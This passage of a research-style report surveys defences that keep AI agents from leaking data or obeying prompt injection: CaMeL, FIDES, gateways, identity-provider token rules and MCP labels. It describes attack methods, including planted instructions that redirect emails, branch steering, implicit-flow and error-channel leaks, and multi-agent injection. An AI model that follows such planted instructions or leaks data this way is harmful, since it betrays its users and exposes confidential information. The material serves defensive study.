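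Kravchenko and colleagues also prove that if a call fails because its recipients aren't allowed to read the data, the agent cannot fix this by reading more, since more data can only shrink the set of permitted readers. Someone has to authorise that call, or a trusted program has to remove the secret. The agent can avoid the problem by reading the document in a temporary copy of its conversation that returns only an answer from a fixed list, though an attacker who controls the text can still make the copy return a wrong answer from the list. In 1,320 runs with APPA's protection, the researchers observed no successful attacks, and agents completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks.

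*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), developed at around the same time as FIDES, reduces label creep by deleting text from the agent's context. Before each step, a second model or a measure of the model's attention estimates which parts of the context matter for the next call. The client removes the other parts, so their labels no longer apply. On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its policies and lost less than 2% of task performance. If the estimate is wrong, the agent may lack text it needs, but the deleted text can't leak through that call, although the choice of what to delete may still depend on secret data.

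A company could also divide the work among several agents, so that sensitive data read by one agent doesn't restrict the others. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this with random tasks of 4 to 20 tool calls and no language model. They measured the share of calls that involved sensitive data or came after the agent had received some. The share fell when more agents divided the work, when agents could communicate directly and when a few agents made all the sensitive calls. But even the best arrangement left some calls restricted, and adding agents creates more connections to monitor, from 10 with 5 agents to 190 with 20 if every agent can contact every other. Some restricted calls were inevitable because the simulation had no way to relax a label, but the result suggests that better design alone won't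 remove the need for exceptions.

### When a session ends

According to *MemLineage* (2026), FIDES erases its labels when the agent's run ends. If Dana's agent saves a note about the discount on Monday and a new run reads it on Thursday, the client may treat the note as unrestricted and let the agent post it. MemLineage stores a trust label with each saved item and signs the two together, so that a later change to the label can be detected.

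*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar case, in which an agent saves a confidential forecast and includes it in a report three days later. The paper's system, NeuroTaint, examines an agent's logs afterwards and traces data across sessions. To find implicit flows, it replaces a suspect source with neutral text and checks whether the agent would still have made the call. On the paper's own benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint scored 0.928 out of 1 on a combined measure of missed flows and false alarms, against 0.522 for a baseline called FIDES. That baseline flags known paths from one tool to another, so the comparison doesn't measure how well the FIDES planner blocks calls. Dana's company could use NeuroTaint to find out how the discount got out, but only after Sam had read it.

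## How CaMeL fixes the plan and checks where each value came from

FIDES calls its planning model again after every tool result, and the model may open a hidden variable. CaMeL (short for CApabilities for MachinE Learning), which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, finishes planning before the agent reads any tool results. It then checks labels on each call, much as FIDES does.

### One model plans and another reads

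A request passes through CaMeL like this:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. It never receives a tool result.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from free text, such as an address in an email, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns a value in a form that the program specifies.
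4. The interpreter attaches labels, which CaMeL calls capabilities, to every value. They record the value's sources (where it came from) and its readers (who may read it). A value computed from others takes on the restrictions of all of them.
5. Before a tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a small function that receives the arguments and their labels. It allows the call or denies it with a reason.

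One of CaMeL's policies covers a banking tool that changes a password. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that the policy allows the call if the new password came from a trusted source and otherwise denies it, because the password "does not come from the user".

The design also has a privacy advantage. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, points out that the company running the privileged model never receives the user's files, and that the quarantined model could be small enough to run on the user's own machine. Dana could then ask about the contract without sending its text to an outside AI company.

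### Sending Bob the document

CaMeL's designers use an example that Willison reproduces. A user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. The privileged model might write:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
name     = quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
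document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose the client had the two models but no labels, as in Willison's Dual LLM pattern. An attacker who can edit the notes replaces Bob's address with their own. The quarantined model returns the new address, and the program runs the same five lines and sends the document to the attacker. Separating the models stops the attacker from adding a step, but the program already has a step that sends a file to whatever address the notes give.

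CaMeL's interpreter labels the address as coming from the notes. If the email policy requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter stops the call and the client can ask the user. It would also stop an email to Bob's real address, which came from the same notes, unless the policy accepts addresses the user has approved before.

The attacker could instead leave Bob's address alone and change the document's name, so that Bob receives the wrong file. A check on the recipient would miss this, but a policy that compares the recipient with the document's allowed readers would catch it if Bob isn't one of them.

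### Dana's update as a program

When Dana asks for an update on the supplier deal, the privileged model might write three lines: read the contract, have the quarantined model draft two sentences from it, and post the draft in the project channel. The interpreter's labels would be:

| Value | Source | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| The channel's name | Dana's request | Everyone |
| The contract | File service | Dana, Lee |
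| The draft, with the pricing sentence | File service, through the quarantined model | Dana, Lee |

Under the same readers policy as in FIDES, the interpreter refuses the post because of Sam. If the policy checked only that the channel's name came from Dana, the interpreter would allow it.

Fixing the plan in advance does not prevent this leak. Dana asked for a post, so the program contains one from the start, and an attacker doesn't need to add or redirect anything. Only the readers check prevents the leak, which matters because some of the published tests of CaMeL were run with the policies switched off.

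The interpreter allows the private answer because Dana is one of the contract's readers. It also allows the dictated post, because the privileged model copies Dana's sentence into the program as fixed text that anyone may read. The sentence stays labeled as readable by anyone even if Dana also asks a private question about the contract in the same request, because CaMeL's privileged model, unlike the planning model in FIDES, can never read the contract.

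### When the steps depend on the data

Suppose Dana asks her agent to deal with the action items in Lee's latest email. CaMeL's privileged model has to write the program without reading the email, which might ask for a meeting, a refund or a file. FIDES can open the email, accept the more restrictive label and plan from there, but its policies may then block the actions Lee asked for. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* concludes that both designs struggle when untrusted data specifies the steps.

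*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and everyday errands, each of which requires the agent to adapt its plan to something it finds on the way, such as a page that tells it to log in first. With no defence, GPT-4o completed 53.3% of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro 51.7%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 60.0% and Llama 3.3 70B 10.0%. With CaMeL, none of the four models completed any.

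AgentDyn contains only tasks that CaMeL handles badly, so CaMeL's score of zero doesn't mean it would fail at most everyday work. But AgentDojo, the source of most of its good results, favours CaMeL, since by the same researchers' count only 6 of its 97 tasks need replanning. DRIFT, a defence that also plans first but can revise its constraints along the way, completed 30% to 37% of the AgentDyn tasks with the three stronger models. The test did not include FIDES.

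A program can also contain branches for situations that the privileged model anticipates. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* uses many more of these branches, for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. Roughly half of the steps in the screen programs were fallbacks that a given run never used. The resulting agent kept up to 57% of the performance of the strongest unprotected models.

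The more branches a program has, the more paths an attacker can steer the agent into. The same researchers placed fake cookie notices inside advertisements. The program already contained a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. They call this attack branch steering. Policies do little to prevent it, because the screen coordinates of a click don't show what the click will do.

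### Reruns with the policies off and on

Garby and colleagues separated the effect of the fixed plan from the effect of the policies by running CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policy checks off and then on. They used GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. The suite has 16 user tasks and 9 attacks, and they repeated everything three times. Some of CaMeL's attacked runs did not finish, so the totals differ.

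| Model and setting | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, policies off | 32 of 48 | 96 of 135 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2, policies on | 18 of 48 | 70 of 233 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 34 of 48 | 104 of 144 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 18 of 48 | 148 of 357 | 0 of 357 |

The fixed plan alone stopped nearly all the attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in a program written for the user's task. Two attacks of this kind succeeded anyway, both on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model had written a loop with a case for every tool, which could carry out any instruction in the file, so whoever wrote the file could choose what the agent did.

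Turning the policies on stopped the remaining five attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. That seems like a poor trade against prompt injection, but it tells us little about Dana's leak, where the fixed plan offers no protection. With only 16 tasks, the completion rates also have margins of error of more than 20 percentage points either way. However, Garby and colleagues cite a similar drop for TypeGuard, a system with comparable rules, which went from completing 15 of 21 Slack tasks to 8 when its policies were on. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard's designers observe that many of these tasks involve flows that no secure policy would permit. They suggest asking the user to confirm such calls, which would presumably recover some of the lost tasks.

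A second drawback is that the model has to write a working program. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL with its designers' code and policies on 15 open-weight models, 13 of which had 12 billion parameters or fewer. Successful attacks fell from 2,322 to 20 in 13,935 runs, and 17 of the 20 occurred on one small model. But the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 59.4% to 24.9%, and CaMeL used 93.7 thousand tokens per run, compared with 28.0 thousand for the unprotected agent. On 8 of the 15 models, the final program failed to run in more than 15% of cases, even after up to ten repair attempts, and on one model it failed in 68%.

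Larger models did not reliably write better programs. In the Gemma 4 family, the share of runs without a working program fell from 22.9% with the smallest model to 3.3% with the largest, but Xu and colleagues found no significant trend with capability across all 15 models. Better programs would probably not recover the tasks lost to the policies, because the policies would still refuse the same calls. Both of Garby and colleagues' models ended up at 18 tasks.

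Two other reruns had similar results. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each planted instruction over six rounds to get it past the defence. This raised the attack success rate against a filter called PIGuard from 0% to 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini. Across ten defences and five models, CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed on four of the five models. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on all 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, and it completed 49. Another 22 failed because the program didn't do what the user wanted, so the policies account for only part of the loss.

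### Someone has to write the policies

According to Ma and colleagues, CaMeL resists reworded attacks only if its policies are correct. Nikolaou and colleagues count 28 policies for tools with side effects in AgentDojo's four simulated settings, plus rules for labelling the results of 46 other tools. A real client would need such policies and rules for every tool its user connects. For Dana's two tools, someone has to write the rule about readers and make sure the client can look up who may open the file and who is in the channel. The providers hold both lists, which is a reason for them to supply labels or policies themselves.

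CaMeL's designers acknowledge that users must write and maintain the policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies himself.

Xu and colleagues' proposed defence, CapLite, avoids the problem by deriving its rules from the tools' descriptions. A model commits to every consequential call before the agent reads any data. Code then allows a call only if each recipient, amount or destination matches a value in the user's request. No attack succeeded against CapLite in the same 13,935 runs. It completed 29.0% of tasks under attack, compared with 27.2% for CaMeL, and used less than a fifth of the tokens.

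It would let Dana's leak through, however. She named the channel in her request, so the destination passes, and CapLite doesn't restrict the text of a message. It can automatically derive rules about where a message goes and who chose the destination, but not about who may read a particular contract, because a tool's description doesn't include that information.

### Policies that judge one call at a time

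Suppose Dana's company requires Lee's approval before any text from a contract leaves the company. A CaMeL policy receives the current call, its arguments and their labels. The labels record the history of each value, but not whether the agent asked Lee beforehand.

CaMeLoT adds rules about the order of events. It translates the privileged model's program into a finite-state machine and uses a model checker, a tool that examines every possible path, to check the program against the rules before it runs. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path and the privileged model tries to repair the program. This is possible because CaMeL, unlike a FIDES agent, has its whole plan in advance.

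Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeLoT on a scenario in which an agent handles security alerts. They wrote seven rules, such as "get approval before cutting a computer off from the network", and seven programs that each broke one. CaMeLoT caught all seven violations, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL's policies can express, so the result illustrates that limit and doesn't measure how often CaMeL would catch violations in practice.

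By checking in advance, CaMeLoT could reproduce only 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies. The other six depend on facts available only when the program runs, such as who can read a shared file. Dana's rule about readers also depends on such facts, so the interpreter would still have to enforce it.

### Leaks that the labels miss

CaMeL catches simple implicit flows. For example, it blocks an email if the decision to send it depends on a private bank balance. Garby and colleagues found a way around this. Their program sets a flag called "rich" to true, then resets it in a branch that runs only when the balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the branch, so the interpreter never adds the balance's restriction to the flag. An email that depends on the flag then goes out, and the recipient learns that the balance is high.

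Errors can also leak information. When a program fails, the privileged model writes another. The loop that manages these attempts runs outside the interpreter, so no label covers the fact that an attempt failed. If a policy blocks an attempt only when some secret condition holds, each attempt reveals a yes or no about the secret, and enough attempts reveal all of it. CaMeL censors error messages to limit this leak, but offers no formal guarantee. Both leaks require a program written to extract the secret. An honest planning model is unlikely to write one, so these leaks probably matter less for an accident like Dana's than for a compromised model.

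A loop count can leak private information even if nobody intends it to. If Dana asks her agent to read a private file and look up each supplier it names on a public website, the website's operator can learn how many suppliers there are by counting the requests. A policy on lookups could prevent this leak, but policies often let tools that only read data run freely.

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* that trackers like CaMeL also lose a value's label between requests, once its text enters the model's conversation. Dana might ask privately about late delivery, read the answer, and then type "now tell the channel". If the client has added the answer to the conversation, the privileged model can copy it into its next program as though Dana had typed it.

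TACIT, an alternative to CaMeL, keeps classified text inside a sealed wrapper. The agent's code can process the text, but a compiler rejects any program that tries to print or send it. The user sees the real text on a separate channel, while the agent receives only asterisks. In 131 trials with each of two models, no secret reached the agent's output. On AgentDojo's tasks, TACIT blocked all but one injection and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL. It doesn't cover leaks through timing or whether a program finishes.

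### Agents that are secure only alone

In many products, one agent calls other agents as if they were tools. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested whether such a system is secure when each agent runs CaMeL. They asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. It could call one agent that could query the database and another that could send emails and Slack messages. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

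The database agent and the coordinator both treated the planted text as untrusted data, and their programs didn't change. But the coordinator then included the summary in a message to the notification agent. The notification agent's privileged model treated this message as its user's request, followed the planted instruction and added a line that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

They also prove that the problem is general. Suppose a system has at least two agents, one of them has a tool that returns untrusted data, and any agent can pass what it reads to the agents it calls. Then some user request will let untrusted data change another agent's plan. If the agent that reads the data calls others, it can put the data in their instructions. Otherwise, it returns the data to the agent that called it, which can include the data in its next instruction.

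The remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each call between agents into an instruction and a set of variables that the receiving agent's privileged model cannot read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's result, and the variables keep their labels when they pass between agents. Each set-up was tested on a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents, with 949 attacked runs for each of five models. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against the separate CaMeL agents had passed from one agent's data into another's instructions. The 0.2% is small partly because the attacks were standard ones not written to exploit this gap.

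On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most failures to fixing the plan before reading any data. Some programs requested one date range, received data for a nearby one and kept running.

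All these runs had CaMeL's policies switched off, so they don't test a case like Dana's, but the same gap would let the pricing sentence leak. If one agent reads her files and another posts for her, the posting agent receives the sentence inside its instruction. Its interpreter labels the sentence as the user's own words, readable by everyone, and allows the post. Although both agents belong to Dana, the posting agent, like the chat company, can't distinguish the leak from a post she dictated. With multi-CaMeL, the sentence would arrive as a variable that only Dana and Lee may read, and the posting policy would refuse it. This works only if both agents run an interpreter that keeps the labels. Dana can arrange that for her own agents but not for one that another company runs.

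## What gateways and shared identity providers can add

If the client that runs Dana's agent doesn't track labels, and her company can't change it, the company could bring in a third party that deals with both services, such as a gateway or a shared identity provider. A gateway is a proxy that sits between the client and the tools and handles all tool calls. A shared identity provider is the service employees use to sign in to their work applications, and it can also decide which applications an agent may connect to.

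### What a gateway receives

When Dana's agent reads the contract, the gateway receives the request and the full text that comes back. When the agent posts, the gateway receives the message and the channel name. It therefore has the records that the file company and the chat company keep separately. It can distinguish the leak (a read and then a post) from the dictated post (only a post) and the private answer (only a read), so the proof about separate checks doesn't apply to it.

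But the gateway doesn't receive Dana's request or the rest of the model's context. It can enforce a rule about the order of calls, as GitHub can when it receives both calls, but it can't reliably determine whether a post draws on the contract. To be safe, it has to mark the whole session once the agent has read the contract.

To enforce information-flow rules, a gateway needs a history of the session. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) tested a proxy that hides tools outside an agent's role and checks each call, and no model called a forbidden tool. But Dana's role covers both files and chat, so a proxy that judges calls one at a time would allow both the file read and the chat post.

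### One level for the whole session

SAMOS is a gateway that keeps such a history. Ntousakis describes it in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (2026), a master's thesis at Brown University. Every tool has a read label, which records whether it draws on confidential sources, and a write label, which records whether its destinations are confidential. Each label is either high or low. The tool's developer supplies the labels, and whoever deploys the tool can change them. A session works like this:

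1. The session starts at low unless the user declares it high.
2. The first tool call sets the session's level.
3. Later calls update the level.
4. The gateway blocks a call whose label conflicts with the level.

In Dana's case, the file tool would have a high read label and the posting tool a low write label. Reading the contract would raise the session's label to high, and the gateway would then block the post.

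Giving each tool two labels is much less work than labeling every document, but it is coarse. The posting tool has one write label for all channels. If that label is low, an agent that has read the contract can't post in a channel that only Dana and Lee can read, even though both are allowed to open the contract. If it is high, the pricing sentence reaches Sam. Ntousakis acknowledges that two levels may be too few to separate different kinds of private data.

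SAMOS also assumes that tool providers are honest. The attacker who built the weather server in *Trivial Trojans* could have given it a high write label, which would have let it receive the bank balance. An administrator would need to check the labels of any tool from outside the company.

### The GitHub case

The thesis works through one version of the GitHub attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated. In this version, the planted issue leads the agent to copy personal details from a private repository's README file into a public one.

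With SAMOS, the call that lists the issues reads a public repository, so the gateway sets the session to low. When the agent tries to read the private README, the gateway blocks the read because a low session may not read high data. The agent then has no private text to publish and can still work on the genuine issues.

This is stricter than the usual confidentiality rule, which would permit the private read and block only the later public write. It also keeps text that an attacker wants out of the agent's context, but it stops a developer from having an agent use notes in a private repository to fix a public bug. If Dana's agent had looked up the supplier on a public website first, the rule would have stopped it from opening the contract, even to answer her privately.

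Ntousakis writes that each call updates the session with "the new confidentiality level" but doesn't specify whether a later call can lower it. If it can, an agent might read a private file, lower the session's level by reading a public page, and then publish the private text. To prevent this, a gateway would have to keep the highest level the session has reached.

The labels also have to match what a tool does on each call. GitHub's file-reading tool works on both public and private repositories, so no fixed label is right for every call. The thesis suggests that the tool could return the repository's classification with each result, or that GitHub could offer separate tools for public and private files. Separate tools make the policy easier to analyse, but they add complexity and rely on the model to choose the right one.

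The walk-through shows that a simple gateway could stop this attack, but not how many ordinary tasks the gateway would interrupt. The thesis reports no other measurements.

### What session-wide marking blocks needlessly

Suppose Dana asks whether the contract changes the price for late delivery, and her agent reads the contract and answers her privately. Later in the same session, she dictates the pricing sentence from the supplier's press release and asks the agent to post it. The gateway records a read of the contract followed by a post of that sentence, just as it did for the leak. It must therefore treat the two sessions alike, either blocking a post that Dana is entitled to make or permitting the leak.

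FIDES tracks individual values inside the client, so it can distinguish these cases if the contract stays in a variable. The table compares FIDES with two gateways. One uses SAMOS's two levels, with a low write label on the posting tool, and the other keeps a list of permitted readers for the session.

| Post made after the agent has read the contract | Policy | Gateway with two levels | Gateway with lists of readers | FIDES, contract in a variable |
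|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update quoting the contract, in the project channel | Forbids it | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Sentence that Dana dictated, in the project channel | Allows it | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Lunch invitation, in the project channel | Allows it | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Summary of the contract, in a channel for Dana and Lee | Allows it | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

If the planning model in FIDES opens the contract, its results become the same as those of the gateway with lists of readers.

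A gateway still blocks far fewer harmless posts than a chat company acting alone. In the earlier example of 1,000 posts a day with 20 leaks, random blocking stopped 49 harmless posts for every leak. Suppose 100 of those posts, including all the leaks, come from sessions in which the agent has already read a restricted file. The gateway would block those 100, which is four harmless posts for every leak. The ratio depends on how people work. If an agent reads a restricted file first thing each morning and stays in one session all day, the gateway could block nearly all its posts.

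The nearest measurement comes from the FIDES experiments. The basic agent with policy checks also kept a single label for everything it had read, and it completed fewer tasks than FIDES in every setting except travel. A gateway with labels of the same quality would probably do about as well as that agent. But unlike following individual values, marking everything doesn't depend on how the model used the contract, so it also stops the thumbs-up that depends on a penalty clause, provided the reaction tool counts as a write.

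Shorter sessions would reduce needless blocks. Ntousakis suggests that an agent in a high session could start a separate, low session, with a different agent and context, to fetch public information. Dana could likewise open a new session to post from the press release. But the gateway has to detect where sessions begin and end. SAMOS starts one whenever a client connects to a server, but MCP no longer has sessions, so a gateway has the same difficulty as GitHub in deciding which calls belong together. If it relies on an identifier from the client, a faulty client could send a new identifier between the read and the post, and the gateway would treat the post as part of a new, low session.

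### Calls that go around the gateway

SAMOS works only if every call passes through it, and users have to enter the gateway's address in their client's configuration instead of the tools' addresses. If Dana adds the chat service directly, the gateway receives the read but not the post. An agent with a command line or a web browser may also be able to reach a service without a registered tool, and Dana can copy the agent's private answer into the channel herself. A company can block some of these routes by restricting the network, or by having its services issue tokens only to the gateway so that direct connections fail. The gateway's operator also receives everything the agent reads, which may be acceptable when the operator is an employer but less so when it is a company that sells the gateway as a service.

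### Access through a shared identity provider

An identity provider can control which services an agent gets tokens for, but normally not under ordinary OAuth. Even when Dana signs in to both services through the same identity provider, her agent requests access to the chat service from the chat company's authorization server. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026) point out in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* that this connection is not visible to the identity provider.

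Their IETF draft defines a pattern called Cross App Access, which adds the identity provider to the exchange:

1. Dana signs in to her agent through the company's identity provider, and the client receives a signed statement of who she is.
2. The client sends that statement back to the identity provider and asks for access to the chat service, usually naming the API and the scopes it wants.
3. The identity provider checks the request against the administrator's policy. If it agrees, it returns a signed grant addressed to the chat company's authorization server, possibly with fewer scopes.
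4. The chat company's authorization server validates the grant, applies its own policy and issues an access token.
5. The client uses the token to call the chat service directly.

In the draft's example, the identity provider's grant lasts five minutes and the access token lasts 24 hours. The identity provider receives Dana's identity, the client, the service, any API and scopes named, and the time, but not the calls that follow.

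MCP has adopted this pattern as an optional extension called enterprise-managed authorization. Carleton (2026) announced in June that the extension was stable. Administrators keep a list of approved MCP servers, and Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* explains that the identity provider can check an employee's groups and role before it issues a grant. Anthropic offers the feature in beta, starting with Okta as the identity provider. Seven tool providers, including Asana and Figma, supported it at launch, according to Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*.

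The main purpose is convenience and central control over which services employees connect. Okta (2025) explains that the user never sees a consent screen, and that a new employee's applications connect automatically at the first login. An agent may therefore hold tokens for files and chat from its first day. The administrator now makes the two separate decisions that Dana made under ordinary OAuth, and can consider the combination.

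Not every agent will use this route. Parecki and colleagues recommend it only for clients that can keep a credential secret, and recommend the ordinary consent screen for other clients, which often include programs on a user's own machine. Administrators using Anthropic's feature can require a connector's connections to go only through the identity provider. But according to Anthropic's *Enterprise Managed Auth*, Claude can issue the signed statement to a tool provider itself, in which case the company's identity provider presumably plays no part in that exchange.

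### Refusing a second token

An identity provider could apply a Chinese Wall policy to services. It would keep a list of the tokens each agent had obtained for each user and a list of conflicting pairs. If Dana's agent already had a token for reading contracts, the identity provider would refuse it a token for posting in chat, and vice versa.

Such a rule doesn't depend on the model or on an honest client. Without a chat token, the agent can't post the pricing sentence in any wording, react with a thumbs-up or follow a planted instruction to do either, unless it has another way into the chat service. The drawback is that the identity provider decides before it knows what the agent will do. Its records of the three sessions, and of the one in which Dana asks a private question and then dictates a post, depend on when the agent requests its tokens:

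| Session | Calls the gateway receives | Token requests, if the agent connects at login | Token requests, if the agent connects when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leak | Read contract, post | Contracts, chat | Contracts, chat |
| The dictated post | Post | Contracts, chat | Chat |
| The private answer | Read contract | Contracts, chat | Contracts |
| A private question, then a dictated post | Read contract, post | Contracts, chat | Contracts, chat |

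With automatic connection at login, all four records are the same. The identity provider can grant both tokens, which permits the leak, or withhold one, which prevents either dictated posts or private answers. The two companies had the same choice when they made separate checks.

If the agent connects only when it needs a service, the identity provider can tell the first three sessions apart, but it cannot tell the leak from the fourth session. Even this works only when the agent has no tokens left over from earlier work. If the agent got a 24-hour chat token in the morning for a dictated post, that token would still be valid in the afternoon. The identity provider would then have to refuse the contract token instead, and Dana would lose her private answer.

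If tokens expired sooner, the agent would have to return to the identity provider more often for a new decision. Anthropic notes that administrators can shorten token lifetimes without inconveniencing users, because renewal needs no action from them. The identity provider could also cancel the chat token when it grants the contract token. Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* describes revoking an agent's tokens across all its sessions in response to threats. But the contract can remain in the agent's context or saved notes after its token expires or is cancelled, so the identity provider couldn't safely issue a new chat token just because the contract token had run out.

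The rule also requires a separate "contract-reading token". If the file service has a single scope for all files, an agent that has opened only the lunch menu has the same kind of token as one that has opened the contract. The file company could publish its restricted files as a separate API with its own address, and the draft lets a client name the API it wants. An agent with access only to ordinary files could then still post, but an agent with a contract token couldn't, even if it had never opened a contract. The rule would therefore block more than a gateway that blocks posting only after the agent reads a contract.

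The identity provider would also have to decide whether to count tokens per agent or per person. If it counted them per agent, Dana could use one agent for contracts and another for chat, and text could pass between them. If it counted them per person, her travel agent couldn't post an itinerary if her contracts agent had a contract token.

### What current products and drafts do

The policy that Parecki and colleagues describe is based on the client, the user and the access requested. Their draft doesn't mention tokens that the agent already holds, though it doesn't prevent an administrator from using that information. MCP's documentation lists groups, roles and conditional access rules. Okta's *Assess AI agents that have privileged OAuth scopes* describes a product that flags AI agents' grants with risky scopes. But it assesses the scopes of each grant, and "read contracts" and "post messages"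 might each look ordinary. None of these documents defines a rule that refuses an agent one token because it holds another.

Hardt (2026), who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, comes closer in *AAuth Protocol*, a proposed alternative to OAuth for agents. A "person server" represents the user. The agent can propose a "mission", a plain-language description of what it intends to do, for the user to approve. When the agent later wants a token for a service, the person server can consider the mission and the log of the agent's earlier requests. If the log included a contract token, the server could refuse the chat token or ask Dana about the combination, which nobody does under ordinary OAuth. The draft leaves that rule to each person server's policy. Hardt published version 11 in September 2026 as an individual draft, which no IETF working group had adopted.

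Dana's mission would probably be something like "tell the project channel where the supplier deal stands". That task needs both tokens, so a person server that checks only whether a request fits the mission would grant them. McGuinness, in *AAuth now has a mission layer*, raises a related problem with an earlier version. The mission is free text, and independent services may disagree about what it permits. An optional list of approved tools doesn't settle such disagreements, because it names the tools but not the files or channels the agent may use them on.

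Cancelling a mission may also come too late. McGuinness gives the example of a user who stops an agent before a bulk data export, but the export goes ahead because the agent had already submitted the request. Similarly, if a person server cancelled Dana's chat token when it noticed the contract in the log, Sam might already have read the post.

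## How providers can label data for clients to enforce

Dana's client can follow the pricing sentence from the contract into the post, but the file company holds the contract's list of readers, R, and the chat company holds the channel's list of members, M. The client needs both lists to check whether M ⊆ R, so the two companies are the obvious source of labels.

### Labels attached to calls and results

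In June 2026 Microsoft published a prototype that sends labels through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It puts them in `_meta`, a field MCP provides so that clients and servers can attach extra information to their messages. A client that doesn't recognise the labels can ignore them and work as before.

One round of the loop goes like this:

1. The client asks a server for its tools, and the server attaches a policy to each tool's description.
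2. The client calls a tool, and the server attaches labels to the result.
3. The client carries those labels forward as the agent works, as FIDES does.
4. When the model requests another call, the client attaches labels to the call and its arguments.
5. A policy engine, which is ordinary code on the client's side, runs the tool's policy and allows the call, denies it or asks a person.
6. If the call goes ahead, the server can use the labels on the arguments to work out the label of the new result.

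A label can cover a whole message or one part of it. In Microsoft's example of a post to its Teams chat service, the call as a whole is labeled "untrusted" and "public", while the message text is labeled "trusted" and readable by two named users. A part without a label takes the label of whatever contains it.

In the FIDES team's email example, where text based on Priya's and Marco's emails could go only to Alex, the mail server has to supply nothing more than the names on each message. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the permitted readers would be

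{Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco},

and the agent could answer Marco without asking. The client doesn't have to judge whether sales figures are sensitive.

### A policy that looks up the channel's members

A tool's policy can be a reference to a well-known rule or a short program in Rego, a language for writing policies. Microsoft extended Rego so that a policy can call the server's own read-only tools before it decides. Its policy for posting to a Teams channel has three steps:

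1. If only trusted data has entered the agent's context, allow the post.
2. Otherwise, fetch the channel's members and remove everyone who may read the text. If nobody is left, allow the post.
3. If somebody is left, ask the user and list those people.

Suppose Dana's two companies adopt this scheme and use the same identifiers for people. The contract arrives labeled with the readers {Dana, Lee}, and the file service marks it as untrusted because the supplier wrote part of it. When the agent tries to post its update, the policy fetches the list of people who could read it, {Dana, Lee, Sam}, and removes Dana and Lee. Sam remains, so Dana gets a prompt before Sam can read the update.

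If the file service had marked the contract as trusted, step 1 would have let the post through, as the permissive combination in FIDES does. To catch accidents like Dana's, her company would want to remove step 1 and accept more prompts.

The sample's prompt lists user IDs, so unless the client looks up the names, Dana would have to recognise Sam from a 36-character string. An empty member list passes step 2, so an implementation must not treat a failed lookup as an empty channel. The check covers only the members at the time of posting, so someone who joins the channel later may be able to scroll back and read the sentence.

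With a label on the text, the chat company no longer receives the same call for the leak and the dictated post, and it could compare the permitted readers with the members itself. However, it would have to trust the client's label, and it would learn that Dana's text came from something only she and Lee may read.

### How GitHub labels its repositories

GitHub worked with Microsoft on the prototype and added labels to the results of its MCP server, which users have to switch on. pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the documentation page for the label code, gives these rules:

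| Result | Who may read it | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| File in a public repository | Public | Untrusted |
| File in a private repository | Private | Trusted |
| Issues in a public repository | Public | Untrusted |
| Issues in a private repository | Private | Untrusted |
| Search across several repositories | Private if any match is private | Untrusted |

Microsoft's article describes issues in private repositories as trusted, so GitHub's code is more cautious than the article.

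Files in a private repository count as trusted because only collaborators can add or change them, whereas anyone can propose a change to a public repository. But a collaborator can save a document that an outsider wrote, such as a supplier's draft contract. The label is based on who could save the file, so an instruction hidden in the draft would arrive marked "trusted".

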